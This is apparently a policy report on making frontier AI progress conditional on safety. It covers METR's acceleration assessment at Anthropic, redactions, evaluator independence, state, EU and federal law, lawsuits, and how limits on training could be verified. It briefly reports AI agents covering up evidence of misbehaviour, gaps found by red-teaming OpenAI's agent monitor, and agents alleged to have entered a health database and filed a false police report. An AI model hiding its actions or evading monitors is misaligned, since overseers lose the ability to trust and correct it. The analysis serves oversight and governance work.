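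This only works if the logs are accurate. In October 2026 METR warned that AI agents are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other critical security systems. Before relying on the logs, an evaluator may therefore have to check that neither staff nor agents can edit them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

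METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and by how much. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

METR described its access as unprecedented. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR lists measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. An employee might still have more access. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could study the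 unreleased models' scores but could not test the models however it liked.

The part of the analysis that METR could publish uses Anthropic's capability index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
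| The same question with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from measurement. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

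Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise carried on at the old pace. Access to the scores of later, unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend. Those scores also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so confirmation bias seems unlikely to explain the result.

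METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. AI on its own was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

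These guesses matter for the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which depends partly on whether progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. If research runs at 2.0 times the old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, research without AI would run at 1.2 times the old speed. Anthropic would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without AI, short of a doubling. At 3 times the old speed, the same calculation gives 2.1. The older period probably included some help from AI, which would push both results up. METR's central figures therefore do not show that Anthropic had observed a doubling, but its range easily includes one.

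The policy also counts expected acceleration, and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was not describing her own investigation, thought Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The report can't have been the only reason for the announcement, because Anthropic had already begun to revise its public warnings. But Anthropic had seen the findings before publication, since it had to decide what to redact.

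Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on many of the tests in the assessment's index, which makes recent gains harder to measure. The tests consist of well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks ability in messier work. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's, because models that improve faster on well-specified tasks may not be improving twice as fast in every respect.

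### Anthropic's August risk report

On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's public August report on the risks from automated research. In the report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, which was much less definite.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to do its own calculation, and one indicator came out at 1.97 times the normal speed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

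The public statement understated both the acceleration and Anthropic's uncertainty about it. It is hard to call the statement false, since 1.97 is less than two, but nobody can measure acceleration to within 0.03, and two was the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Readers would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was clearly below that threshold, when the company thought it might be above it.

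METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but disagreed about whether they had crossed a threshold meant to give early warning. An early warning should come before the danger, so low risk was not a good reason to present a borderline case as a clear one.

Only someone who had seen both versions could have found the discrepancy. Outsiders usually look for weak arguments in a company's published report, and they would have missed it that way. The finding is therefore probably the best evidence so far that deep access is worth having.

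### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's acceleration assessment, and METR could not overrule it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

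Anthropic explained that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. This is a reasonable concern, since rivals could have copied a detailed account of how Anthropic makes training more efficient. But Anthropic benefits from secrecy and also decides how much is necessary, and the redactions prevent the public from checking METR's reasoning or judging whether Anthropic removed too much.

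Redactions had mattered less in some of METR's earlier work:

| METR's work | Effect of the redactions |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 | None on the conclusions |
| Risk assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | No further redaction was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report, November 2026 | METR could describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
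| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the GPT-5 evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR said the redacted material was mainly details of the checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that companies' own AI agents might start operating outside the companies' control.

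The difference probably has more to do with the question than with the companies. A company has to reveal facts about its safety measures to show that a model can't escape its monitors, but to show how fast its research is going, it has to reveal facts about the research itself, which rivals want most. A pacing condition based on AI R&D acceleration will therefore depend on the evidence companies have the best commercial reason to hide.

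Several measures could reduce the problem without publishing everything. A government agency could receive the full report in confidence. A second evaluator could read the unredacted version and say whether METR's public summary is fair. Companies could also agree to release redacted evidence after a year, when most of it would be of little use to rivals. Mowshowitz is grateful that Anthropic allowed the investigation at all, but thinks Congress should want to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

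Anthropic controlled what was checked as well as the wording. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there is no reason to think Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But Anthropic itself had proposed this division as one of three measures of the pace of AI development. If companies can drop a check partway through, a condition that relies on that check can stop working even if no one violates it.

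### Is METR independent enough?

In September, soon after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as an example, Gyges argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to check the company meaningfully.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds a financial link through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI that gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also funded the organisation from which METR separated in 2023. METR has mostly cut that financial tie, but Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded.

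In another example, from the acceleration assessment, one member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That was the right way to handle it, but similar conflicts are likely because few people can do this work and the companies pay them very well. A rule against evaluators joining a company for a year or two after examining it would help, though it would also make evaluator jobs harder to fill.

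Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part if free tokens don't count as payment, but Gyges argues that they do, because tokens are what AI companies sell. METR seems less likely to meet the operational part, because it can't assess Anthropic without access that Anthropic can withdraw.

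The evidence since September is mixed, but some of it counts against the idea that METR would be lenient with its friends. In May METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low, and it expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. In November METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's claim about the factor of two and objected to the redactions. It also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its access to companies. An evaluator without that worry might have said more, and outsiders cannot know whether METR held anything back.

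Gyges's point about size is stronger. Two and a half people cannot check most of what a company with thousands of employees does, however independent they are. Having several evaluators would help, and would also make it harder for a company to punish one of them for a critical report. Several evaluators would help less if the company could choose which of them to invite back.

### What bank supervisors can and cannot do

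Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators. Regulators keep teams of supervisors at the largest American banks, where they read internal records, question staff and watch how the bank manages its risks. These supervisors work for the government and can demand documents, order a bank to change its practices, and impose penalties. The bank cannot remove them or edit their findings.

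Supervisors usually can't publish what they find, however, because American law treats a bank's examination reports and ratings as confidential. METR, by contrast, can publish its conclusions but can't make Anthropic act on them. Gyges therefore has good reason to call the comparison with banks misleading. Embedded evaluators of the kind Anthropic has invited work inside the company they examine, as bank supervisors do, but they have neither the supervisors' legal powers nor their right to stay.

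Even with those powers, bank supervisors have failed in ways that AI evaluators could easily repeat. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. Beim found a culture of deference, in which supervisors who worked alongside bankers came to accept the bankers' view and were reluctant to challenge them. An evaluator who spends years in an AI company's offices and depends on its staff to explain its systems could become deferential too. Regulators can rotate supervisors between banks to prevent this, but rotation is harder when only a few dozen people have the necessary skills.

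Banks have also been able to choose a more lenient supervisor. In 2007 Countrywide, then one of America's largest mortgage lenders, changed its legal status so that the Office of Thrift Supervision would oversee it. That agency was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Several of those firms collapsed or were rescued in the financial crisis, and Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the agency. A frontier developer that chooses its own evaluators has even more freedom than Countrywide did.

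Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors failed in a different way, by noticing problems but not getting them fixed. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. Access and legal authority were not enough without a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

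### Publishing without the power to stop

A published finding can still change what a company does. In summer 2026, for example, one employee of METR and one of the research organisation Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they found gaps in it. OpenAI later widened its monitoring. It also said that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, although METR had not evaluated that claim (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026).

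OpenAI had an interest in fixing its monitoring because the gaps could have harmed OpenAI itself. An evaluator's advice is less likely to be enough when a company would lose its lead by following it. METR's arrangement with Anthropic did not require the company to slow down if METR found a doubling, or to wait for METR's opinion before using a new model.

Publication also works only if somebody reacts, for example if customers leave, investors worry, or lawmakers ask questions. But customers who want the most capable model may not mind a finding that its developer is making progress twice as fast as before, and investors may even welcome it.

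Gyges argues that Anthropic could have signed a legal agreement with an auditor that gave the auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Such an agreement would not need a new law. Northgate, for example, could agree that its model automatically loses access to the training code if the evaluator reports a score above 60%, and regains it only when the evaluator confirms that the monitoring has passed its test.

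Such an agreement would put much more pressure on the evaluator, since a mistaken report could make the company lose months of work. The evaluator would need legal protection, and the company would need a quick way to appeal. Both would also need a measure precise enough to justify a stop. METR's estimate of acceleration is too imprecise for that, since the actual figure could plausibly be 1.3 or 3.

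## What do laws require, and what would proposed laws add?

No American law yet makes AI progress conditional on safety work. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer decides what to promise in its framework. The European Union goes further. Its officials can order a model off the market, and developers that sign its code of practice agree not to proceed while they judge the risks unacceptable. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, but it acted under export controls and had no published safety test.

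### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, reduce catastrophic risks, and decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use.

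None of this sets a limit, so a developer could conclude that an internal model posed a catastrophic risk, tell the state, and continue training, as long as its own framework allowed that. But SB 53 also requires the developer to comply with its framework, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. If OpenAI ignored its promise to halt development at its Critical threshold, for example, California's attorney general could sue.

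The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on computing every fifteen minutes. A developer can also change a promise instead of breaking it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law did not prevent this. The law may even encourage developers to promise less, since a vague promise is harder to break.

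Some important models may fall outside the reporting rules. A developer must publish a risk summary with each new "frontier model", but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released this year fell below the definition's threshold of 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises this arrangement and argues that a federal agency should be able to set safety standards and hold companies to them.

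The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53 but requires faster incident reports and sets higher fines for repeat violations. It also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This condition on development is administrative. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and a developer that has filed it and paid its share of the state's costs can train a model of any capability.

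Legislatures in New York and California both passed bans on unsafe releases before the states settled on disclosure laws. According to the *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the June 2025 version of New York's law prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final text repealed that version. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

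Illinois added outside audits with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

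The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the framework rules, not whether its models are safe enough. A company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. A failed audit could lead to a fine but would not stop a model. Still, an annual audit would make it harder for a company to break a promise quietly. The independence rule may need interpreting, because METR, an obvious candidate for the work, accepts free use of companies' models.

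### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models and places extra duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

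The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. No American state has given its officials a comparable power over a model they consider unsafe.

The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter comes close to making frontier AI progress fully conditional on safety. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them and assess the model again before going ahead. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

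Each developer defines "acceptable" for itself, although it must justify its criteria to the Commission's AI Office. The Act also applies only to models that reach the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. That limits what the Act can do about recursive self-improvement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
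| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Condition for developing a model | None | A filed disclosure statement | A filed disclosure statement | Risk assessment and reduction; under the code, risks the developer judges acceptable |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
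| Who can stop an unsafe model | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The European Commission, within the EU market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### The federal government and Anthropic's two models

The Trump administration has mostly opposed binding rules. In May 2026 the president postponed signing an order that would have asked companies to show the government certain models before release. The law firm Cravath's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) reports that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. By then several developers had reportedly agreed to give the government early access.

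According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order President Trump signed in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (June 2026) covers the suspension of one of them, Mythos 5. Anthropic could offer both models again from 1 July.

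Export controls let the US government bar companies from sending certain goods and technology abroad without permission. Under some of these rules, sharing technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export. A company that sells a model online to customers everywhere would find it hard to exclude every foreign citizen, which helps explain how a trade rule can take a model off the market.

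Lawfare's article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. OpenAI's behaviour supports this, because the company initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen the government make a rival withdraw two models has good reason to ask before releasing its own, even if the order calls the process voluntary.

A normal licensing system has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what result would have kept Anthropic's models on the market, or what changed by July. State laws impose public duties but give nobody the power to stop a model, while the federal government has shown that it can stop one without publishing its test. Amodei's November outline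 of legislation would require "a well-defined administrative process" for any decision to block a model (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Four ways to pace development by law

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published the most detailed set of proposals for restricting progress itself within the United States. It offers them as tentative ideas from less than a week's work. Its team would start with the simplest and move towards those that need more preparation, choosing only one of the second and third:

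1. **A temporary pause.** Companies may not improve their frontier models, including internal ones. One way to enforce this is to require that they use all their computing power to run existing models for customers.
2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** For example, companies must use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, and the government adjusts the shares as it measures capabilities.
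3. **A cap on the models that do AI research.** Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help.
4. **A maximum level of risk.** Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company must stay below a limit.

Under the second option, if Northgate had 100,000 chips, 70,000 would serve customers, 25,000 would do safety research, and only 5,000 would be left for training and testing more capable models. Safety research can also improve capabilities, and the project assumes in its modelling that this would help about as much as another 5% of the chips.

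Northgate might label capabilities work as safety work to avoid the rule. To prevent this, the project proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything in the safety share, with limited exceptions. An inspector would then not have to decide what counts as safety work, and a company that used those chips for capabilities would be giving the results to its competitors. But companies may keep their best methods out of these experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the research less relevant to frontier models. The project therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

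The nine-month rule is a much stronger version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. At a company that finishes a model every 60 days, the newest model allowed to do AI research would be four or five generations behind. The public could have a model months before the company's researchers used it to build its successors. This reverses the usual order and gives society time to notice problems. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which the project thinks they could learn to do.

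The project considers the risk limit the best option if the government does it well. It is the only one of the four that would directly reward a company for making its models safer. A company could choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, and go faster in return. The project's example limit is a 1% chance per company per month of AI irreversibly taking over. That limit is far from safe, because if three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. If the same development took 30 months, the total would be about 60%, so a monthly limit has to fall as the schedule gets longer to keep the total risk the same.

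Nobody can measure such a risk to the nearest percentage point, and the project acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for low estimates. A hostile government could also use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of computing power would be harder to misuse this way because it applies to every company equally.

The project's members all favour aggressive pacing by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start now, but they all support immediate trials so that the government and the companies learn how to run such a system before they need it.

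### Bills in Congress

*The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. It would count any loss of control or theft of a frontier model, whereas all three state laws count loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, as far as anyone has reported, so under the state laws developers and regulators could argue over whether it qualified under another part of the definition, such as the clause on models that deceive their developers. The broader definition matters for pacing because a government that hears only about deaths and injuries learns about failures too late to slow development.

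Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough".

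The word "imminent" is a problem because a pacing rule has to apply when a model is helping to build a more dangerous successor, and such a model may pose no imminent risk. The government would also have to prove its case with evidence that the company holds. Six weeks later, Amodei's outline called for testing by the government or by organisations it licenses, and did not limit the power to block a model to imminent risks. Anthropic's public position had become stricter, though the outline was an essay and not a draft bill.

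Congress may soon take up the subject. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Senate Democrats have said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto any regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said America cannot pause because China won't.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, a law's effect depends largely on who has the burden of proof. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, was close to a doubling but too imprecise to show whether the company's speed had doubled. If a law required development to stop at twice the old speed, the government probably couldn't prove that Anthropic had reached the limit, and Anthropic probably couldn't prove that it hadn't. Work would therefore probably continue if the burden were on the government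 and stop if it were on Anthropic.

| Proposal | What triggers a restriction | Evidence and burden of proof | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | An imminent catastrophic risk | The government has to convince a court | A court |
| AI Futures Project: computing shares | Too little computing power for customers or safety research | Auditors check computing records and published research | The government, by raising the shares |
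| AI Futures Project: nine-month rule | Use of a newer model for AI research | Auditors review what each model does | The government, for AI research only |
| AI Futures Project: risk limit | Estimated risk above the limit | Outside assessors average their estimates | The government |

For severe risks, the burden of proof should fall on the developer, because it holds the evidence. Courts are slower than regulators but harder for a government to misuse, so a sensible compromise might let a regulator order a short stop immediately but require it to convince a judge before extending the stop.

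### Asking the courts to stop development

Some groups are seeking limits in court rather than waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable ones.

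In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits argue that the companies are breaking California's law against unfair business practices by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property. The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

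To sue under that law, private groups must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the suit may meet this requirement. Winning the order would be much harder. The judge would need a way to measure "more capable", and would be setting policy for a whole industry under a general consumer law. The freeze would also preserve today's rankings, because Anthropic could keep its strongest internal model while a weaker rival could not catch up. The order as reported includes no safety milestone that would lift the freeze, so the freeze would not be conditional on safety progress.

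Two other requests are closer to conditions. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over harm to users, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued OpenAI over similar harms. They want an order that bars the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The order would put the burden of proof on OpenAI. Because nobody yet knows how to ensure alignment, it could amount to a ban on developing them.

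In response to Florida, OpenAI pointed out that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and said that rules should apply to the whole industry, not just one company. That is a fair objection to setting policy through individual lawsuits. Companies that slow down together may also be sued. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports an antitrust suit over the companies' efforts to coordinate a slowdown.

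### Do companies lobby against the audits they praise?

Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he says OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. In the same month, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress for independent assessment of frontier models.

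OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, who leads its work on strategic futures, admitted that the company had no such policy yet and called that "the big issue". Neither answer addresses the charge about audits. OpenAI could consistently prefer one federal audit to several state ones, and its reply to Florida suggests that it does. But there is no federal audit requirement, so defeating a state's proposal leaves that state with no compulsory audit.

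Asking for changes to a bill is also different from trying to defeat it. In Illinois, the Daily Herald reported, lawmakers amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect companies' secrets. Those were reasonable things to clarify, and the audits stayed in the law. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, which could be a serious drawback because a company may finish several generations of models in a year.

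## Can limits on training be verified between rivals who do not trust each other?

Two rival governments could probably check a limit on the size of training runs, but nobody has yet built all the equipment needed to do so without exposing secrets. A limit on research would be much harder to check, because a data centre full of AI research agents looks a lot like one that serves customers. The United States and China have agreed to neither kind of limit. Their leaders' meetings in September and November 2026 produced a channel for handling AI incidents and some spoken assurances about human control.

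An evaluator embedded at a company works under the laws of one country, whose courts can punish the company for lying. No court has that power over two rival governments, so each has to assume that the other might cheat and that the other's inspectors might be spies. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, states' ability to reach an agreement may depend on whether they can check each other's compliance.

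### Why start with the chips?

Chips are easier to count than trained models, which are files that anyone can copy, or new training methods, which may fit on a page. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for starting with computing power because frontier AI needs it, outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, and inspectors can measure it. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China, can make them.

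Suppose a country wants to train a model secretly with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. To finish in 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), the country would need:

chips = 10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

At 2025 prices, these chips would cost about $900 million. With cooling and networking, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes.

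A cheater could also use fewer chips for longer. About 8,000 chips would do the same work in a year on 11 megawatts, which is easier to pass off as a factory's power use. A strict limit is harder to verify than a loose one because smaller runs need fewer chips and are easier to hide. A run of 10^24 operations takes only 290 chips for 100 days, or 80 chips for a year, and 80 chips fit in ten ordinary servers.

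### What each method can find

Inspectors have to find out whether the other side is using its declared chips as agreed, and whether it has any others.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What secrets it exposes | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and tracking | Chips that disappear between the factory and a declared site | Older or secretly made chips, and what any chip is doing | How many chips each owner has, and where | Makers have sales records, but rival states share no register |
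| Site inspection | Extra chips, unapproved wiring, disabled monitors | Undeclared sites, and most of what the software does | The site's layout, equipment and security | Routine at nuclear sites, but not under any AI agreement |
| Power and heat monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Small or scattered sites, and whether chips are training or serving customers | Very little | Yes, with satellites and electricity records |
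| Network monitoring | Heavy traffic of the kind that training usually needs | Work that stays within one group of chips | Customers' data and company methods, unless the monitor hides them | The parts exist, but not a complete system |
| Chips that report their use | Unapproved work on the chip | Work on chips that the owner has tampered with | Whatever the reports contain | Basic versions, but none that a rival state would trust |
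| Re-running parts of a run | False claims about declared work | Work on undeclared chips | Code, data and the model, unless the check happens in a sealed facility | In research, but not for treaty inspections |
| Interviews | Banned research and hidden projects | Projects whose staff lie or stay out of sight | Unpublished ideas | Yes, but not under any AI agreement |
| Whistleblower protection | Violations that only insiders know about | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Whatever the whistleblower reveals | In some national laws, but not between rivals |

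Tracking works best for new chips. The factory records each chip's serial number, every later owner reports where the chip is, and inspectors visit a random sample. A chip can also confirm its location by signing messages with a secret key stored inside it, but anyone who extracts the key can make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

Tracking chips through the supply chain is a more promising way to verify limits on training than searching for large data centres, because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Ten small data centres can do the work of one large one without looking suspicious in overhead images.

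Network monitoring relies on the fact that chips training a model together have to exchange large updates every few seconds, while chips answering customers' questions need little traffic. Inspectors could remove the fast links between racks (cabinets of chips) and cap each rack's remaining connection at, say, 10 megabytes a second. Sending one byte for each of a trillion parameters would then take 28 hours.

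Developers can partly get round a bandwidth cap by sending less data. Covenant-72B, a much smaller model than those at the frontier, was trained with updates that were compressed 146-fold and sent only every 30 steps. With a trillion-parameter model, each five minutes of computation would produce updates that took about 46 minutes to send this way. The cap would therefore slow training about tenfold if the method worked at that scale, which is uncertain.

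Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that machines don't record, such as a hidden site or a banned line of research. But an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret government project would probably be prosecuted for spying. An agreement would have to promise such people immunity, and perhaps asylum.

### How to check a computation without seeing it

Repeating parts of a declared training run gives the strongest evidence about it. Suppose Northgate saves a copy of its unfinished model at 1,000 points and gives inspectors a fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. The inspectors choose 30 of the stretches between copies at random and repeat the training with the declared data and code. If a result does not match the fingerprint of the next copy, they know something is wrong. This takes 3% of the original computing and has about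 a 96% chance of exposing Northgate if it falsified 100 stretches.

The calculation has to give exactly the same result each time. Normally it doesn't, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Software can keep the order the same. Thinking Machines, a developer that does this in its own training, reports a slowdown of about 5%.

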